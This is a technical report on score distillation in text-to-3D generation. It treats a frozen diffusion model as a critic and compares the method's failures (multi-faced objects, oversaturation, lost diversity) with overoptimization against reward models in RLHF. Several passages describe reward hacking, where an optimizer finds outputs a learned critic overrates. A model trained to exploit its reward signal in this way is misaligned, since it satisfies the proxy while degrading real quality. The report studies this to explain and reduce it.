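# What failures of score distillation in text-to-3D show about optimizing against learned critics

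## Background: optimizing against a frozen learned model

Score distillation makes a 3D object from a written description without any 3D training data. It starts from a random 3D volume, renders pictures of it from many directions, uses a text-to-image model to work out how each picture should change to fit the description better, and adjusts the volume to match. The image model was trained only on flat pictures and is not updated during this process. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and showed one of its typical failures. For the prompt "A bulldog is wearing a black pirate hat", a stripped-down version of the system produced a dog with several faces. Pictures from the front and from another side both show a bulldog in a hat looking into the camera, and either picture fits the prompt. The image model receives one picture at a time, so nothing in the procedure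 penalizes the extra face.

A critic is a trained model whose output is used as the objective to optimize. Companies train language models against a different kind of critic, a network that predicts which reply a person would prefer. The usual worry there is overoptimization, where the critic's score keeps rising while true quality falls. This report looks at text-to-3D largely because failures such as a second face on a dog are easy to see, while a decline in the quality of written replies can be hard to notice.

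### What a diffusion model learns

The image models in question are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a picture x, mix in random Gaussian noise ε, and have a network guess the noise. The mixture is

z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

where t sets the noise level. Near t = 0 the picture is almost intact, and near t = 1 almost nothing of it remains. The network receives z_t, the level t and a caption y, and training shrinks the squared error between its guess, written ε_φ(z_t; y, t), and the noise that really went in.

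No network can predict the noise exactly, because many pictures could lie under the same noisy mixture. The best guess under squared error is an average over them, weighted by how probable each one is given z_t. Subtracting the predicted noise from z_t therefore leaves a usually blurry estimate of the clean picture. The predicted noise also equals −σ_t times the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noised pictures. The score points from the current noisy picture towards more probable ones. An ordinary sampler starts from pure noise and follows these predictions through many small denoising steps until a picture appears.

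Text-to-image systems add guidance. The network predicts the noise once with the caption and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̂_φ(z_t; y, t) = (1 + ω) ε_φ(z_t; y, t) − ω ε_φ(z_t; t)

Here ω is the guidance weight. Many papers instead report a "guidance scale", which equals 1 + ω. Poole and colleagues set ω to 100, far above the weights used in image sampling, because smaller weights left their objects oversmoothed.

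### The score distillation loop

The 3D object needs adjustable parameters, θ, and a renderer that turns them into a picture x. DreamFusion uses a neural radiance field, or NeRF: a small network that takes a point in space and returns a density and a colour. For each pixel the renderer sends a ray into the scene, samples points along it, and adds up their colours c_i:

C = Σ_i w_i c_i, with w_i = o_i ∏_{j<i} (1 − o_j)

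Here o_i is the opacity of the i-th stretch of the ray, which grows with the density there. A point contributes a lot to the pixel if it is opaque and little stands in front of it. Every pixel depends smoothly on θ, so the renderer also yields ∂x/∂θ, the effect of each parameter on each pixel. The method needs nothing else from the representation. *A Survey On Text-to-3D Contents Generation In The Wild* (Jiang, 2024) describes several alternatives, including clouds of coloured, semi-transparent 3D Gaussians, which render much faster than a NeRF but can make the optimization unstable.

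One pass of the loop goes like this:

1. Pick a random camera position, anywhere around the object and from slightly below it to directly overhead, and a random light.
2. Render the object from there. DreamFusion renders at only 64 × 64 pixels, the size its image model, Google's Imagen, works at.
3. Pick a random noise level, add noise ε to the render, and run the frozen diffusion model to predict that noise. The prompt gets an extra phrase such as "side view" or "back view" to match the camera.
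4. Subtract the noise that went in from the noise predicted, carry the difference back through the renderer, and nudge θ accordingly.

DreamFusion repeats this 15,000 times for each object and starts from scratch for each prompt. Averaged over the random draws, the update is the score distillation sampling (SDS) gradient:

∇_θ L_SDS = E_{t,ε} [ w(t) ( ε̂_φ(z_t; y, t) − ε ) ∂x/∂θ ]

E stands for the average over noise levels and noise draws, and w(t) is a weight that depends on the noise level. The bracketed term compares the predicted noise with the added noise. Where the prediction is larger, the excess must come from the render itself, and the step removes some of it.

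The formula omits ∂ε̂/∂z_t, the derivative through the diffusion network, which would appear in the full gradient of the diffusion model's training loss. Poole and colleagues dropped this factor because it takes a lot of computation and behaves badly at low noise levels. They had tried minimizing the full training loss, but it gave unrealistic results even when θ was just the pixels of a flat image. They showed that the shortened version is the gradient of a weighted Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Dropping the factor also avoids propagating gradients back through the diffusion network, which they say acts like an "efficient, frozen critic that predicts image-space edits". *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), which uses SDS inside an ordinary image generator, similarly describes the frozen model as a "probabilistic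 critic".

Poole and colleagues already reported the main faults. Some objects repeat their front, often a face, on several sides, which is called the Janus problem after the two-faced Roman god. Colours are oversaturated compared with the same model's ordinary samples, and surfaces and textures are oversmoothed and lose fine detail. Different random seeds give nearly the same object. Sometimes the optimization paints the whole scene onto a flat surface, producing a picture of a squirrel, for example, instead of a three-dimensional one. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (Li, 2026), a doctoral thesis on faster alternatives, still lists oversaturation, repeated faces and low diversity as the characteristic artifacts of the approach.

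### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to give each output a single score, r. The training data are usually pairs of outputs from which a person has picked the better one. The network learns to score outputs so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs, such as replies for a language model or pictures for an image model. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

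Left alone, this process can carry the policy anywhere the reward model happens to give high numbers. The standard brake is a KL penalty. Leng, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Score Distillation*, describe the usual objective before adapting it to 3D. Training maximizes

E_{x∼π} [ r(y, x) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this training began. The penalty charges the policy for moving away from the reference, and β is the price. The best possible policy under this objective is proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(y, x)/β). With a large β it stays close to the reference. With a small β the exponential dominates, and outputs that were rare to begin with take over if the reward model rates them highly enough, whether or not they deserve it.

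Leng and colleagues show overoptimization in 3D on a single prompt, using a reward model to tune part of the text conditioning during score distillation. A higher learning rate led to a higher final reward but a visibly worse object, which they call "reward hacking". Li shows something similar in an image model tuned with reinforcement learning to generate consistent views of one object. The version after 30 rounds of training, which had moved far from the original model in KL divergence, generated a pug without a body. The versions after 15 and 45 rounds had stayed closer to the original and followed their prompts. These examples cover only a few prompts and don't establish a threshold for overoptimization, though in Li's case the damage depended more on distance from the original model than on the amount of training.

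Score distillation differs from training a policy against a reward model in three ways that matter when comparing them. The diffusion model returns a correction for every pixel rather than one number per output. Score distillation usually adjusts one object at a time rather than a policy, which is a distribution over outputs. The diffusion model can also generate images itself, which a reward model cannot.

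### A natural experiment, loosely

In a natural experiment, circumstances vary one factor and leave the others alone without anyone having designed it that way. The score distillation literature comes fairly close to this, because training a large text-to-image model is expensive and most groups instead freeze an existing one and change something else. Lupaşcu, Stupariu and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation*, and Leng and colleagues both distill Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available model, in the same public codebase.

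Score distillation methods keep the critic frozen and vary mainly the objective. Lupaşcu and colleagues list many replacements for the SDS update. Variational score distillation (VSD) subtracts the prediction of a second model, fitted to the current renderings, instead of the added noise. Other variants isolate the guidance term and so avoid very large guidance weights. The representation (NeRFs, Gaussians, meshes) and the wording of prompts also vary. A fault that persists through many objectives while the critic stays the same suggests a problem with the critic or with the way it receives the object, whereas the critic probably didn't cause a fault that disappears with a new objective.

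Lupaşcu and colleagues changed only the cameras, averaging two opposite views in each update where the baseline used one. They kept the same critic, 3D representation, set of 43 prompts from an earlier paper, and budget of 10,000 network calls per object. The share of renders that CLIP, an image–text matching model, paired with the right prompt rose from 74.8% to 83.8%, but a separate automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.560 to 0.431. Neither measure counts the faces on an object. The results show that optimizing against the same critic gives noticeably different objects depending on how views are used in each update.

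Sampling the critic directly is another way to check whether a flaw comes from the critic or from the optimization. Poole and colleagues compared SDS on flat images with ordinary sampling from the same diffusion model, and the SDS images were often more saturated and smoother, and tended to be less varied. The model has evidently learned normal colours, since it produces them when sampled in the usual way, which suggests that the optimization causes the garish ones. Reward models offer no equivalent test. Samples of single pictures can show at most whether a prompt for the back of a dog produces that view, not whether the model would notice that two views contradict each other, which is the central question for the Janus problem.

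These comparisons fall well short of a controlled trial because nobody assigned the variations at random. Researchers test the change they believe in and have an incentive to tune it more carefully than the baselines. A single change can also alter several things at once. MVDream, a version of Stable Diffusion retrained to draw several consistent views at once, changes both the critic and how views are sampled, and Lupaşcu and colleagues object that the two effects then cannot be separated. Researchers also choose their own prompts. Leng and colleagues, for example, tested their more elaborate pipelines on 40 prompts that they had filtered for difficulty. One paper's win over its baselines is therefore weak evidence about causes, much weaker than agreement among groups that wanted to prove different things.

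### Where score distillation stands in 2026

Generators trained on 3D data have largely replaced score distillation for making ordinary 3D assets. As recently as March 2025, the expert ratings in *3DGen-Bench* (2025) placed MVDream, a standard critic for score distillation, among the top three text-to-3D methods. But by then *Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation* (2025) had introduced TRELLIS, a family of models with up to 2 billion parameters trained on a large collection of 3D assets. Its successor, TRELLIS.2, has about 4 billion. *Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that TRELLIS.2 turns an image into a textured object in about 3 seconds at low resolution and a minute at the highest, on one H100 GPU.

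Li puts score distillation at one to ten hours per asset, which is too slow for any interactive tool. *AssetGen* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that produces a mesh ready for real-time rendering in about 30 seconds, or 14 in a faster version. *Sprint3D* (Kuno, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the running time of a public pipeline built on TRELLIS.2 components from 133 seconds to 4.05. The neural networks took only 14% of the original pipeline's time, and most of the rest went into processing the finished mesh. *Sprint3D* also describes the output of current 3D-trained generators as usable for games and product models. These systems are hard to reconcile with Li's May 2026 thesis, which calls methods that borrow from 2D image models "now dominant" and gives score distillation as the example.

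The displacement is less complete for text than for images. In April 2026, *Beyond Prompts* still treated the original TRELLIS as the state of the art among open text-to-3D models, since TRELLIS.2 mainly improved image-to-3D generation. That may matter little in practice, because a text-to-image model can supply the input picture. The shortage of 3D data is a harder limit. Objaverse-XL, the largest public 3D collection in Jiang's survey, holds 10.2 million objects, while image models have billions of captioned pictures. *PixGS* (2026) says that models trained only on 3D data have limited generalization, and *Muses* (2026), which builds fantasy creatures, finds current fast generators inadequate for concepts unlike their training data. Leng and colleagues claim that their score distillation method matches text prompts better than TRELLIS does, but their evidence is side-by-side pictures, which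 is weak support by itself.

Score distillation has held up best where the output format is unusual and very few training examples exist. In *Single-Line Drawing Generation via Semantics-Driven Optimization*, Magne, Binninger and colleagues (2026) set out to generate drawings made of one unbroken stroke. Image models produced several strokes even after fine-tuning on single-line examples, and there is no large enough set of such drawings in vector form. So they used SDS to optimize the control points of a single curve, so the result is always one stroke. *CP4D* (2026) and *Hallo4D* (2026) apply SDS to moving 3D scenes, and *ACEdit* (2026) applies score distillation to repeated image editing.

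Its widest use today is in a descendant that has nothing to do with 3D. Distribution matching distillation takes the VSD update and trains a whole image generator with it in place of a single object, so that a "student" learns to produce in a few steps what its frozen "teacher" needs many steps for. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation*, the technique is now common in fast image generation, real-time video and interactive world models. (They reserve the word "critic" for the second model, the one fitted to the student's output, and not for the frozen teacher.)

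Their experiments show that enlarging the frozen teacher can make the student worse. They kept the student and the fitted model at the smallest of seven sizes and enlarged only the teacher. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. FID improved from 34.0 to 28.5 with a medium-sized teacher, worsened to 40.2 with the second largest, and reached 247 with the largest, where training collapsed. When they enlarged the fitted model along with the teacher, training no longer collapsed and every increase in size helped. Larger diffusion models generally produce better pictures, so a weak teacher cannot explain the collapse. The problem was the training signal, which depends on the difference between the teacher's prediction and the fitted model's, because the fitted model was too small to keep up with the teacher.

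## Theory: what score distillation rewards even when the critic is accurate

If enlarging a teacher can make its student worse, a better critic doesn't guarantee a better result. Even a perfect critic wouldn't guarantee one. If the frozen diffusion model made the best possible noise prediction for every image at every noise level, SDS would still not produce images like the ones the model generates in ordinary sampling, because SDS looks for the most probable image, which in high dimensions can look nothing like a typical one.

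### From a divergence to a likelihood

Take a single rendering x and a single noise level t. Adding random noise to x gives a cloud of noisy images,

q(z_t | x) = N(α_t x, σ_t² I)

a Gaussian centred on a scaled copy of the rendering. The diffusion model describes a second distribution at the same noise level, p_t(z_t | y), which is what results from taking all the pictures that fit the caption y and adding noise to them. Guidance complicates this and comes in later. Poole and colleagues derive the SDS update from the reverse KL divergence between the two distributions:

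KL(q ‖ p_t) = E_q[ log q(z_t | x) ] − E_q[ log p_t(z_t | y) ]

The first term is the negative of q's entropy, which measures how spread out q is. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, and for d pixel values it is (d/2) log(2πe σ_t²). Changing the rendering x shifts q's mean but not its variance, so the first term has zero gradient with respect to x.

Only the second term can respond to the rendering. Averaged over noise levels with weights c(t), minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing

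J(x) = E_{t,ε}[ c(t) log p_t(α_t x + σ_t ε | y) ]

This is the average log-density that the model assigns to noised copies of the rendering. In other words, it is a likelihood.

The SDS formula follows by the chain rule. The gradient of log p_t with respect to the noisy image is the score, which equals −ε_φ/σ_t, and moving x by one unit moves the noisy image by α_t. Setting c(t) = w(t) σ_t/α_t cancels σ_t and α_t, so the descent direction becomes E[ w(t) ε_φ ∂x/∂θ ]. SDS also subtracts the added noise ε from the prediction. This leaves the average update unchanged because ε averages to zero whatever the rendering is. Poole and colleagues keep the subtraction because it makes individual updates less noisy, which speeds up optimization.

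Minimizing the KL divergence between two distributions would make them match if q could change its shape, but q can only change its location. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains what this means for 3D. Once the object and the camera are fixed, the rendered image is a single point, so the objective amounts to maximum likelihood for each view separately. The paper shows that the same holds for VSD when it optimizes one object, and it proposes adding an entropy term across views. In plain SDS, two views are connected only by showing the same object.

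Optimizing many images in parallel doesn't restore the missing spread. Ramanan and Rajagopalan (2026), in *Probability-Flow Distillation*, consider a large set of images that already follows the target distribution exactly, and ask whether SDS would leave it alone. For a suitable weighting, each SDS step moves an image x_0 towards x̂_0, the model's estimate of the clean picture given a noised copy x_t. That estimate is an average over the pictures that could lie under the noise, and averages vary less than the things they average:

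Cov(x̂_0) = Cov(x_0) − E[ Cov(x_0 | x_t) ]

The subtracted term is positive at every noise level above zero, so the update keeps the mean of the set of images but shrinks its spread. SDS therefore moves away from the correct answer even when it starts there. Each image follows the same rule regardless of where the others are, so nothing pushes them apart. Ramanan and Rajagopalan conclude that each image climbs to a local peak of the density, and that which peak it reaches depends on where it starts.

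### The most probable image is not a typical one

Whether it matters that SDS climbs to a peak depends on what the peak looks like. Suppose the true distribution of 64 × 64 colour images were a standard Gaussian, with each of the 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Every sample would look like television static.

The norm of a sample (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is close to √12,288, or about 111. Its standard deviation is about 0.7, so practically all samples have norms between 108 and 114. The density is highest at the image whose values are all zero, which is a uniform grey square if zero stands for mid-grey. Its density is about e^6144 times that of a typical sample, but no one drawing samples would ever see anything like it. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and the region near the grey square has almost no volume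 compared with the thin shell at radius 111.

SDS heads straight for the grey square. With the usual choice α_t² + σ_t² = 1, the noised images also follow a standard Gaussian at every noise level, and the exact noise prediction is σ_t z_t. Putting this into the SDS update and averaging over the noise gives

E_ε[ σ_t (α_t x + σ_t ε) − ε ] = α_t σ_t x

Every step therefore subtracts a positive multiple of x from x, and the image fades to grey from any starting point. The critic makes no errors here, and ordinary sampling from it would correctly produce static.

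Real pictures have structure that static lacks, so the peak of a real image distribution needn't be a grey square. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, examined which images are most probable under trained diffusion models. Their sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level, then follows only the deterministic part of each denoising step, without adding fresh noise. For Gaussian data, this finds the most probable clean image given the noisy one, with negligible error, and for real data it gives a useful approximation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they compared the sampler's results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

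They then applied the sampler to models trained on larger images, including one for photographs of faces (FFHQ-256) and one for churches. Switching at a high noise level gave blank images, switching at a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, and switching late gave blurry pictures. The training data contained no cartoons. They saw a similar pattern in latent diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion.

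Two further tests on faces suggest why. Karczewski and colleagues took 192 test photographs and blurred them to six different strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, blurred and unblurred, likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in an image, measured by the size of its compressed file, with smaller files having higher likelihood. Six sevenths of those images were blurred, some very heavily, and this wide range probably inflates the correlation, which may be weaker among ordinary photographs. Still, the direction fits the toy example, where the most probable image is also the least detailed.

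These tests don't settle whether the models are right, because a heavily blurred face is unlike anything in the training set and nobody knows its true density. A network might rate blurry images highly because it is wrong about them, or because the peak of the true distribution really is bland. The toy example proves only that a bland peak can occur without an error. Karczewski and colleagues also measured the likelihood of clean images, whereas SDS maximizes an average over noised ones, so their cartoons only suggest what SDS would find.

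### The hope that noise would help

Poole and colleagues knew that the modes of high-dimensional models are often far from typical samples. They suggested that training at many noise levels might help diffusion models avoid this problem.

The toy example gives no support for this, since the grey square is the optimum at every noise level and averaging over levels cannot move it. Ramanan and Rajagopalan prove a more general version for a Gaussian target with any mean and any standard deviation ρ, averaging over all noise levels. Under SDS the distance to the target's mean shrinks exponentially, at the rate

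A(ρ) = 1 − ρ arctan(1/ρ)

which is positive for every ρ. For ρ = 1 it is about 0.21. A set of images that starts out spread apart ends up as identical copies of the mean.

High noise levels may put real images at a further disadvantage. When noise hides almost all of a picture, the best estimate of the clean picture is close to the average of all pictures that fit the caption, and an average over many poses and backgrounds is blurry. Poole and colleagues mention a related effect, that the smoothed density may have few separate peaks at high noise levels, which would help explain why different random seeds gave them nearly the same object.

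Still, the hope had some basis. Adding noise smooths out narrow spikes in the density, so an optimizer is less likely to get stuck on one bizarre image whose density the model overestimates. SDS also does produce recognizable squirrels and bulldogs, though a good part of that success is due to guidance.

### Why DreamFusion used a guidance weight of 100

Poole and colleagues report that image samplers at the time used guidance weights between 5 and 30, and suspected that DreamFusion needed 100 because its objective is mode-seeking. Guidance adds a push towards whatever distinguishes pictures with a given caption from pictures in general. An average picture with the caption "a squirrel" is vague, which makes it less distinctively a squirrel, so a strong enough push counteracts the pull towards the average.

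Work on one-step generators, networks that produce an image in a single pass, gives some indirect support to the idea that DreamFusion's guidance weight of 100 was compensating for the entropy gradient that SDS lacks. *Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) trains such a generator with a VSD-style update, whose second model supplies that gradient. Luo found that the best guidance scale for this training was the same as the best scale for ordinary sampling from the frozen model, and used 4.5 in one of the two main setups, which corresponds to ω = 3.5. This suggests that learning from a diffusion model does not always require very strong guidance. The comparison is loose, since a generator of many images differs from a single 3D object in other ways.

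Guidance brings its own distortion, though, and reinforcement learning offers a good way to understand it.

### Guidance as a reward

The optimal policy for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the background section gave without proof, follows in a few lines. Define p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing out the definitions gives

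E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ p_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy π, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π equals p*. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives this same distribution as the target for tuning a diffusion model for a reward.

Now consider guidance on clean images. Mixing the two predictions with weights 1 + ω and −ω corresponds to the density

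p̂(x | y) ∝ p(x | y)^(1+ω) / p(x)^ω = p(x | y) · exp( ω log[ p(x | y) / p(x) ] )

This has exactly the form of p*. The reference is the model's ordinary distribution for the caption, the reward is r = log[ p(x | y) / p(x) ], and ω = 1/β. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals p(y | x)/p(y), so the reward is high for pictures that make the caption easy to guess. The reward has no separate term for realism. Realism depends on the reference distribution, whose influence shrinks as β does.

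Luo proved a version of this result and described guidance as "secretly doing RLHF". In the theorem, the reward is the log-ratio summed over all noise levels, and the guidance scale, 1 + ω, equals 1 + 1/β. A common scale of 7.5 therefore gives ω = 6.5 and β ≈ 0.15, while DreamFusion's ω of 100 gives β = 0.01.

If two pictures are equally probable given the caption but the ratio p(x | y)/p(x) is 10% higher for the first, then with ω = 6.5 the guided density favours the first by a factor of 1.1^6.5, or about 1.9. With ω = 100 the factor is 1.1^100, or almost 14,000. DreamFusion weakened the pull of the reference distribution by a factor of about 15 compared with ordinary image sampling. That comparison is possible because the reward is the same log-ratio in both cases. A β of 0.01 here isn't directly comparable with a β of 0.01 in language-model training, because reward models use an arbitrary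 scale and β only has meaning relative to that scale.

Luo's experiments also show that this built-in reward differs from what people like. With a separate reward model held at a fixed strength, raising the guidance scale from 1.5 to 4.5 improved image-text match, measured by CLIP score, from 30.33 to 31.00, but lowered an automatic rating of aesthetic quality from 5.44 to 5.30. The changes are small and come from one pair of runs, but they are consistent with guidance mainly rewarding images from which the caption is easy to recognize.

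### How the optimum overshoots

A one-dimensional example shows what a small β does. The numbers are invented. Let x measure how red a picture is, on a scale where pictures in general average 0 and pictures captioned "a strawberry" average 1. Suppose that

p(x | y) = N(1, 1) and p(x) = N(0, 1.5)

where the second number in each case is the variance. Up to a constant, the reward is then x − x²/6, which peaks at x = 3. That is much redder than a typical strawberry picture, because a very red picture is even less common among pictures in general than it is among strawberries. The guided density is another Gaussian, and setting its derivative to zero puts its peak at

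x = (1 + ω) / (1 + ω/3)

| Guidance weight ω | β | Most probable x | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no reward | 1 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 0.15 | 2.37 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.94 | 0.17 |

Without guidance, the most probable strawberry picture is an average one. With ω = 100, the optimum is redder than over 97% of strawberry pictures, and nearly all the variety is gone. Optimizing the reward makes the picture too red even though neither distribution contains an error and the reward accurately measures how strongly redness indicates a strawberry.

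This is a plausible explanation for the oversaturated colours of SDS. Vivid colour often helps to identify an object, and an optimizer rewarded for identifiability will keep adding it after the picture has stopped looking natural. Poole and colleagues found, oddly, that weights above 100 worked without severe artifacts. They suggest that limiting colour values to a fixed range helped. The example may also help explain this result, since its optimum is already at 2.79 for ω = 25 and only reaches 2.98 for ω = 250, so most of the damage has occurred by ω = 25.

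How far the optimum overshoots depends heavily on the assumed variances. If both distributions had a variance of 1, the reward would have no peak and the optimum would be at 1 + ω, which is 101 for DreamFusion's weight of 100. So the example explains the direction of the error but can't reliably predict its size.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, found the same exaggeration in a more complex case that they could solve exactly. In this case, captioned images fall into several clusters, and uncaptioned images form a single Gaussian blob in the middle. Guidance magnifies each cluster's distance from the middle roughly in proportion to the guidance scale. It also concentrates samples around the image that the sampler reaches when it starts from zero noise. In a one-dimensional version with clusters at −3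 and 3, their formula puts the peaks at about −27 and 27 for a guidance scale of 10. They also found both effects in large pretrained image models, although the concentration around one image was limited.

Explicit rewards can cause a similar drift. As Luo increased the weight on a model of human preferences, the generator's images became more colourful and more like paintings, and sometimes less realistic. The follow-up paper, *David and Goliath* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), attributes this to the KL penalty. A reverse KL penalty grows slowly as the generator abandons parts of the reference distribution. A generator that keeps only a hundredth of the distribution incurs a penalty of β log 100, or about 4.6β. If the reward model rates painting-like images highly enough, the generator can improve its objective by producing only those. Luo and colleagues replace the penalty with one that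 directly compares the scores of the generator and the reference model, and report that it preserves more diversity.

On this account, guidance cannot fix all of the smoothing either. Where the caption doesn't affect some aspect of a picture, such as the exact arrangement of hairs in a squirrel's fur, p(x | y) and p(x) agree, so the reward from guidance is flat and nothing counteracts the pull towards the average. That would explain why DreamFusion's objects still lacked fine detail at ω = 100, though its 64 × 64 critic would have limited the detail in any case.

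### Where the comparison with reward models breaks down

The argument so far treats guidance as if it acted on clean images. In practice the diffusion model combines its predictions on noisy ones, and this isn't equivalent. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* and several other works make the point, and the equations in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) show where the difference comes from. Write w for the guidance scale, 1 + ω. Rewarding the clean images first and adding noise afterwards gives a density proportional to

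p_t(x_t) · E[ p(y | x_0)^w | x_t ]

whereas guiding at the noisy level gives one proportional to

p_t(x_t) · ( E[ p(y | x_0) | x_t ] )^w

The first is the average of a power, and the second is the power of an average. According to *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), they agree only when w = 1, which means no guidance.

The two densities can be far apart. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a picture that fits the caption with probability 0.9 or from one that fits it with probability 0.1. With w = 7.5, the average of the powers is 0.227, and the power of the average is 0.0055, about 41 times smaller. Guidance therefore undervalues noisy images that could still become pictures that fit the caption well. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) derives the correct score for the first density, which contains an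 extra term that ordinary guidance leaves out. This term depends on how much the caption changes the set of clean pictures that could have produced the noisy image.

The mismatch can itself cause overshoot. *What does guidance do?* (2024) studies two classes of images that don't overlap, so the probability that an image belongs to a given class is always 0 or 1. Raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so the rewarded density is the same for every guidance weight and gives no reason to expect exaggeration. Guided samples nevertheless move towards the points farthest from the other class, and their diversity falls towards zero as the weight grows. The discrepancy goes the other way in Pfrommer and colleagues' example with clusters at −3 and 3. At a scale of 10, the rewarded density peaks at −30 and 30, but the sampler stops somewhat short of those peaks.

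For SDS the mismatch changes the interpretation more than the mathematics. SDS never claims to sample from a rewarded density. It adds up updates from separate noise levels, and with guidance its objective is

J(x) = E_{t,ε}[ c(t) ( log p_t(z_t | y) + ω log[ p_t(z_t | y) / p_t(z_t) ] ) ]

which is a likelihood plus ω times a reward, both measured on noised renderings. That statement is exact for an accurate critic. What fails is the shortcut of describing the result as the peak of one guided distribution over clean images, because no single distribution of clean images need match the guided densities at all noise levels. Luo's theorem defines its reward across noise levels too, so it doesn't rely on the shortcut.

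A different limitation matters more for 3D. Luo's theorem and the formula p_ref · exp(r/β) describe a generator, which has a whole distribution of outputs. A generator trained to the optimum would still produce varied images, because the KL penalty discourages it from putting everything on one of them. For a single object, the entropy part of that penalty is constant, as in the derivation at the start of this section. The optimizer then maximizes r(x) + β log p_ref(x), and the solution is the peak of p_ref · exp(r/β) instead of a sample from it. In DreamFusion, guidance shifts the density towards exaggerated pictures, and the optimizer picks the peak of the shifted density.

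This also limits the analogy with language models. A KL penalty discourages a policy from losing variety, even when β is small. SDS on one object behaves more like a search for the single best reply, with the reference model's log-probability as the only restraint.

### Errors away from the training data

The theory so far assumes an accurate critic, but real critics are networks trained on a finite set of pictures. A diffusion model trains on noised versions of those pictures, while SDS gives it noised renderings, which look like coloured fog early in the process. This mismatch may be harmless at high noise levels, where renderings and photographs are hard to tell apart. At low noise levels, the network receives inputs unlike anything it trained on, and its predictions could be wrong in ways the theory doesn't cover.

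Guidance can magnify such errors. Let e_c be the error in the prediction with the caption and e_u the error in the prediction without it. The guided prediction then has the error

(1 + ω) e_c − ω e_u = e_c + ω (e_c − e_u)

If both predictions have the same error, the errors cancel in the bracket and guidance does no extra harm, but DreamFusion multiplies any difference between the errors by 100. The derivations above don't show which case better describes a half-finished 3D object.

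Reward models have the same weakness. Uehara and colleagues warn that when engineers train a reward model on a fixed dataset, a generative model tuned against it can drift to outputs the dataset doesn't cover, where the predicted reward is high but the real one is low. Because an optimizer moves towards higher predicted reward, it tends to find the places where the critic overestimates the real reward.

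Mathematical bounds on these errors can be useful near the training data but are of little use further from it. Karczewski and colleagues, for instance, derive an upper bound on the average error of their likelihood estimates, but the average is over images that the model generates. Renderings from an SDS run come from a different distribution, so only experiments can measure how badly a critic misjudges them.

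## Controlled experiments on flat images: one prior, different objectives

The simplest way to separate the critic's errors from the effects of the objective is to optimize a flat image instead of a 3D object. The parameters θ are then the image's pixels, and the renderer returns them unchanged, so cameras, lights and 3D representations can't affect the result. Researchers optimize the image against a frozen diffusion model, then repeat with a different objective. Ordinary sampling from the same model shows what it can produce.

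DreamFusion reported an early test of this kind, in which using the full gradient of the training loss failed. Later groups compared many more objectives.

### The comparison on COCO captions

In *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions*, McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2024) picked 5,000 captions at random from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. For each caption, they started from a random image and took 2,500 optimization steps against Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the same learning rate for every method. They optimized the image in Stable Diffusion's compressed form, an array of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers that a decoder turns into a picture.

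They measured quality by FID, the Fréchet inception distance. A network trained to classify photographs first converts every picture into a list of features. FID then treats the features of the generated pictures as one Gaussian and those of real photographs as another, and computes the distance between the two:

FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr( Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^(1/2) )

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features of generated (g) and real (r) pictures. A lower FID is better. FID tends to be higher when computed from fewer pictures, so its values are best compared within one experiment. McAllister and colleagues also computed a version that uses CLIP features.

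The comparison included SDS, VSD, the team's own method, and two 2023 attempts to repair SDS: noise-free score distillation (NFSD) and classifier score distillation (CSD).

| Method | FID | CLIP FID | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (20 steps) | 49.12 | 16.56 | 0.05 |
| VSD | 59.22 | 18.86 | 16.02 |
| McAllister and colleagues | 67.89 | 20.31 | 4.48 |
| SDS | 86.02 | 28.39 | 4.48 |
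| CSD | 89.96 | 27.07 | 6.21 |
| NFSD | 91.70 | 29.25 | 7.20 |

SDS took about 90 times as long as ordinary sampling and produced much worse pictures from the same network. VSD closed 73% of the quality gap between SDS and ordinary sampling, and McAllister and colleagues' method closed about half. So for flat images, the frozen model can already make good pictures, but SDS loses much of that ability through the way it optimizes against the model.

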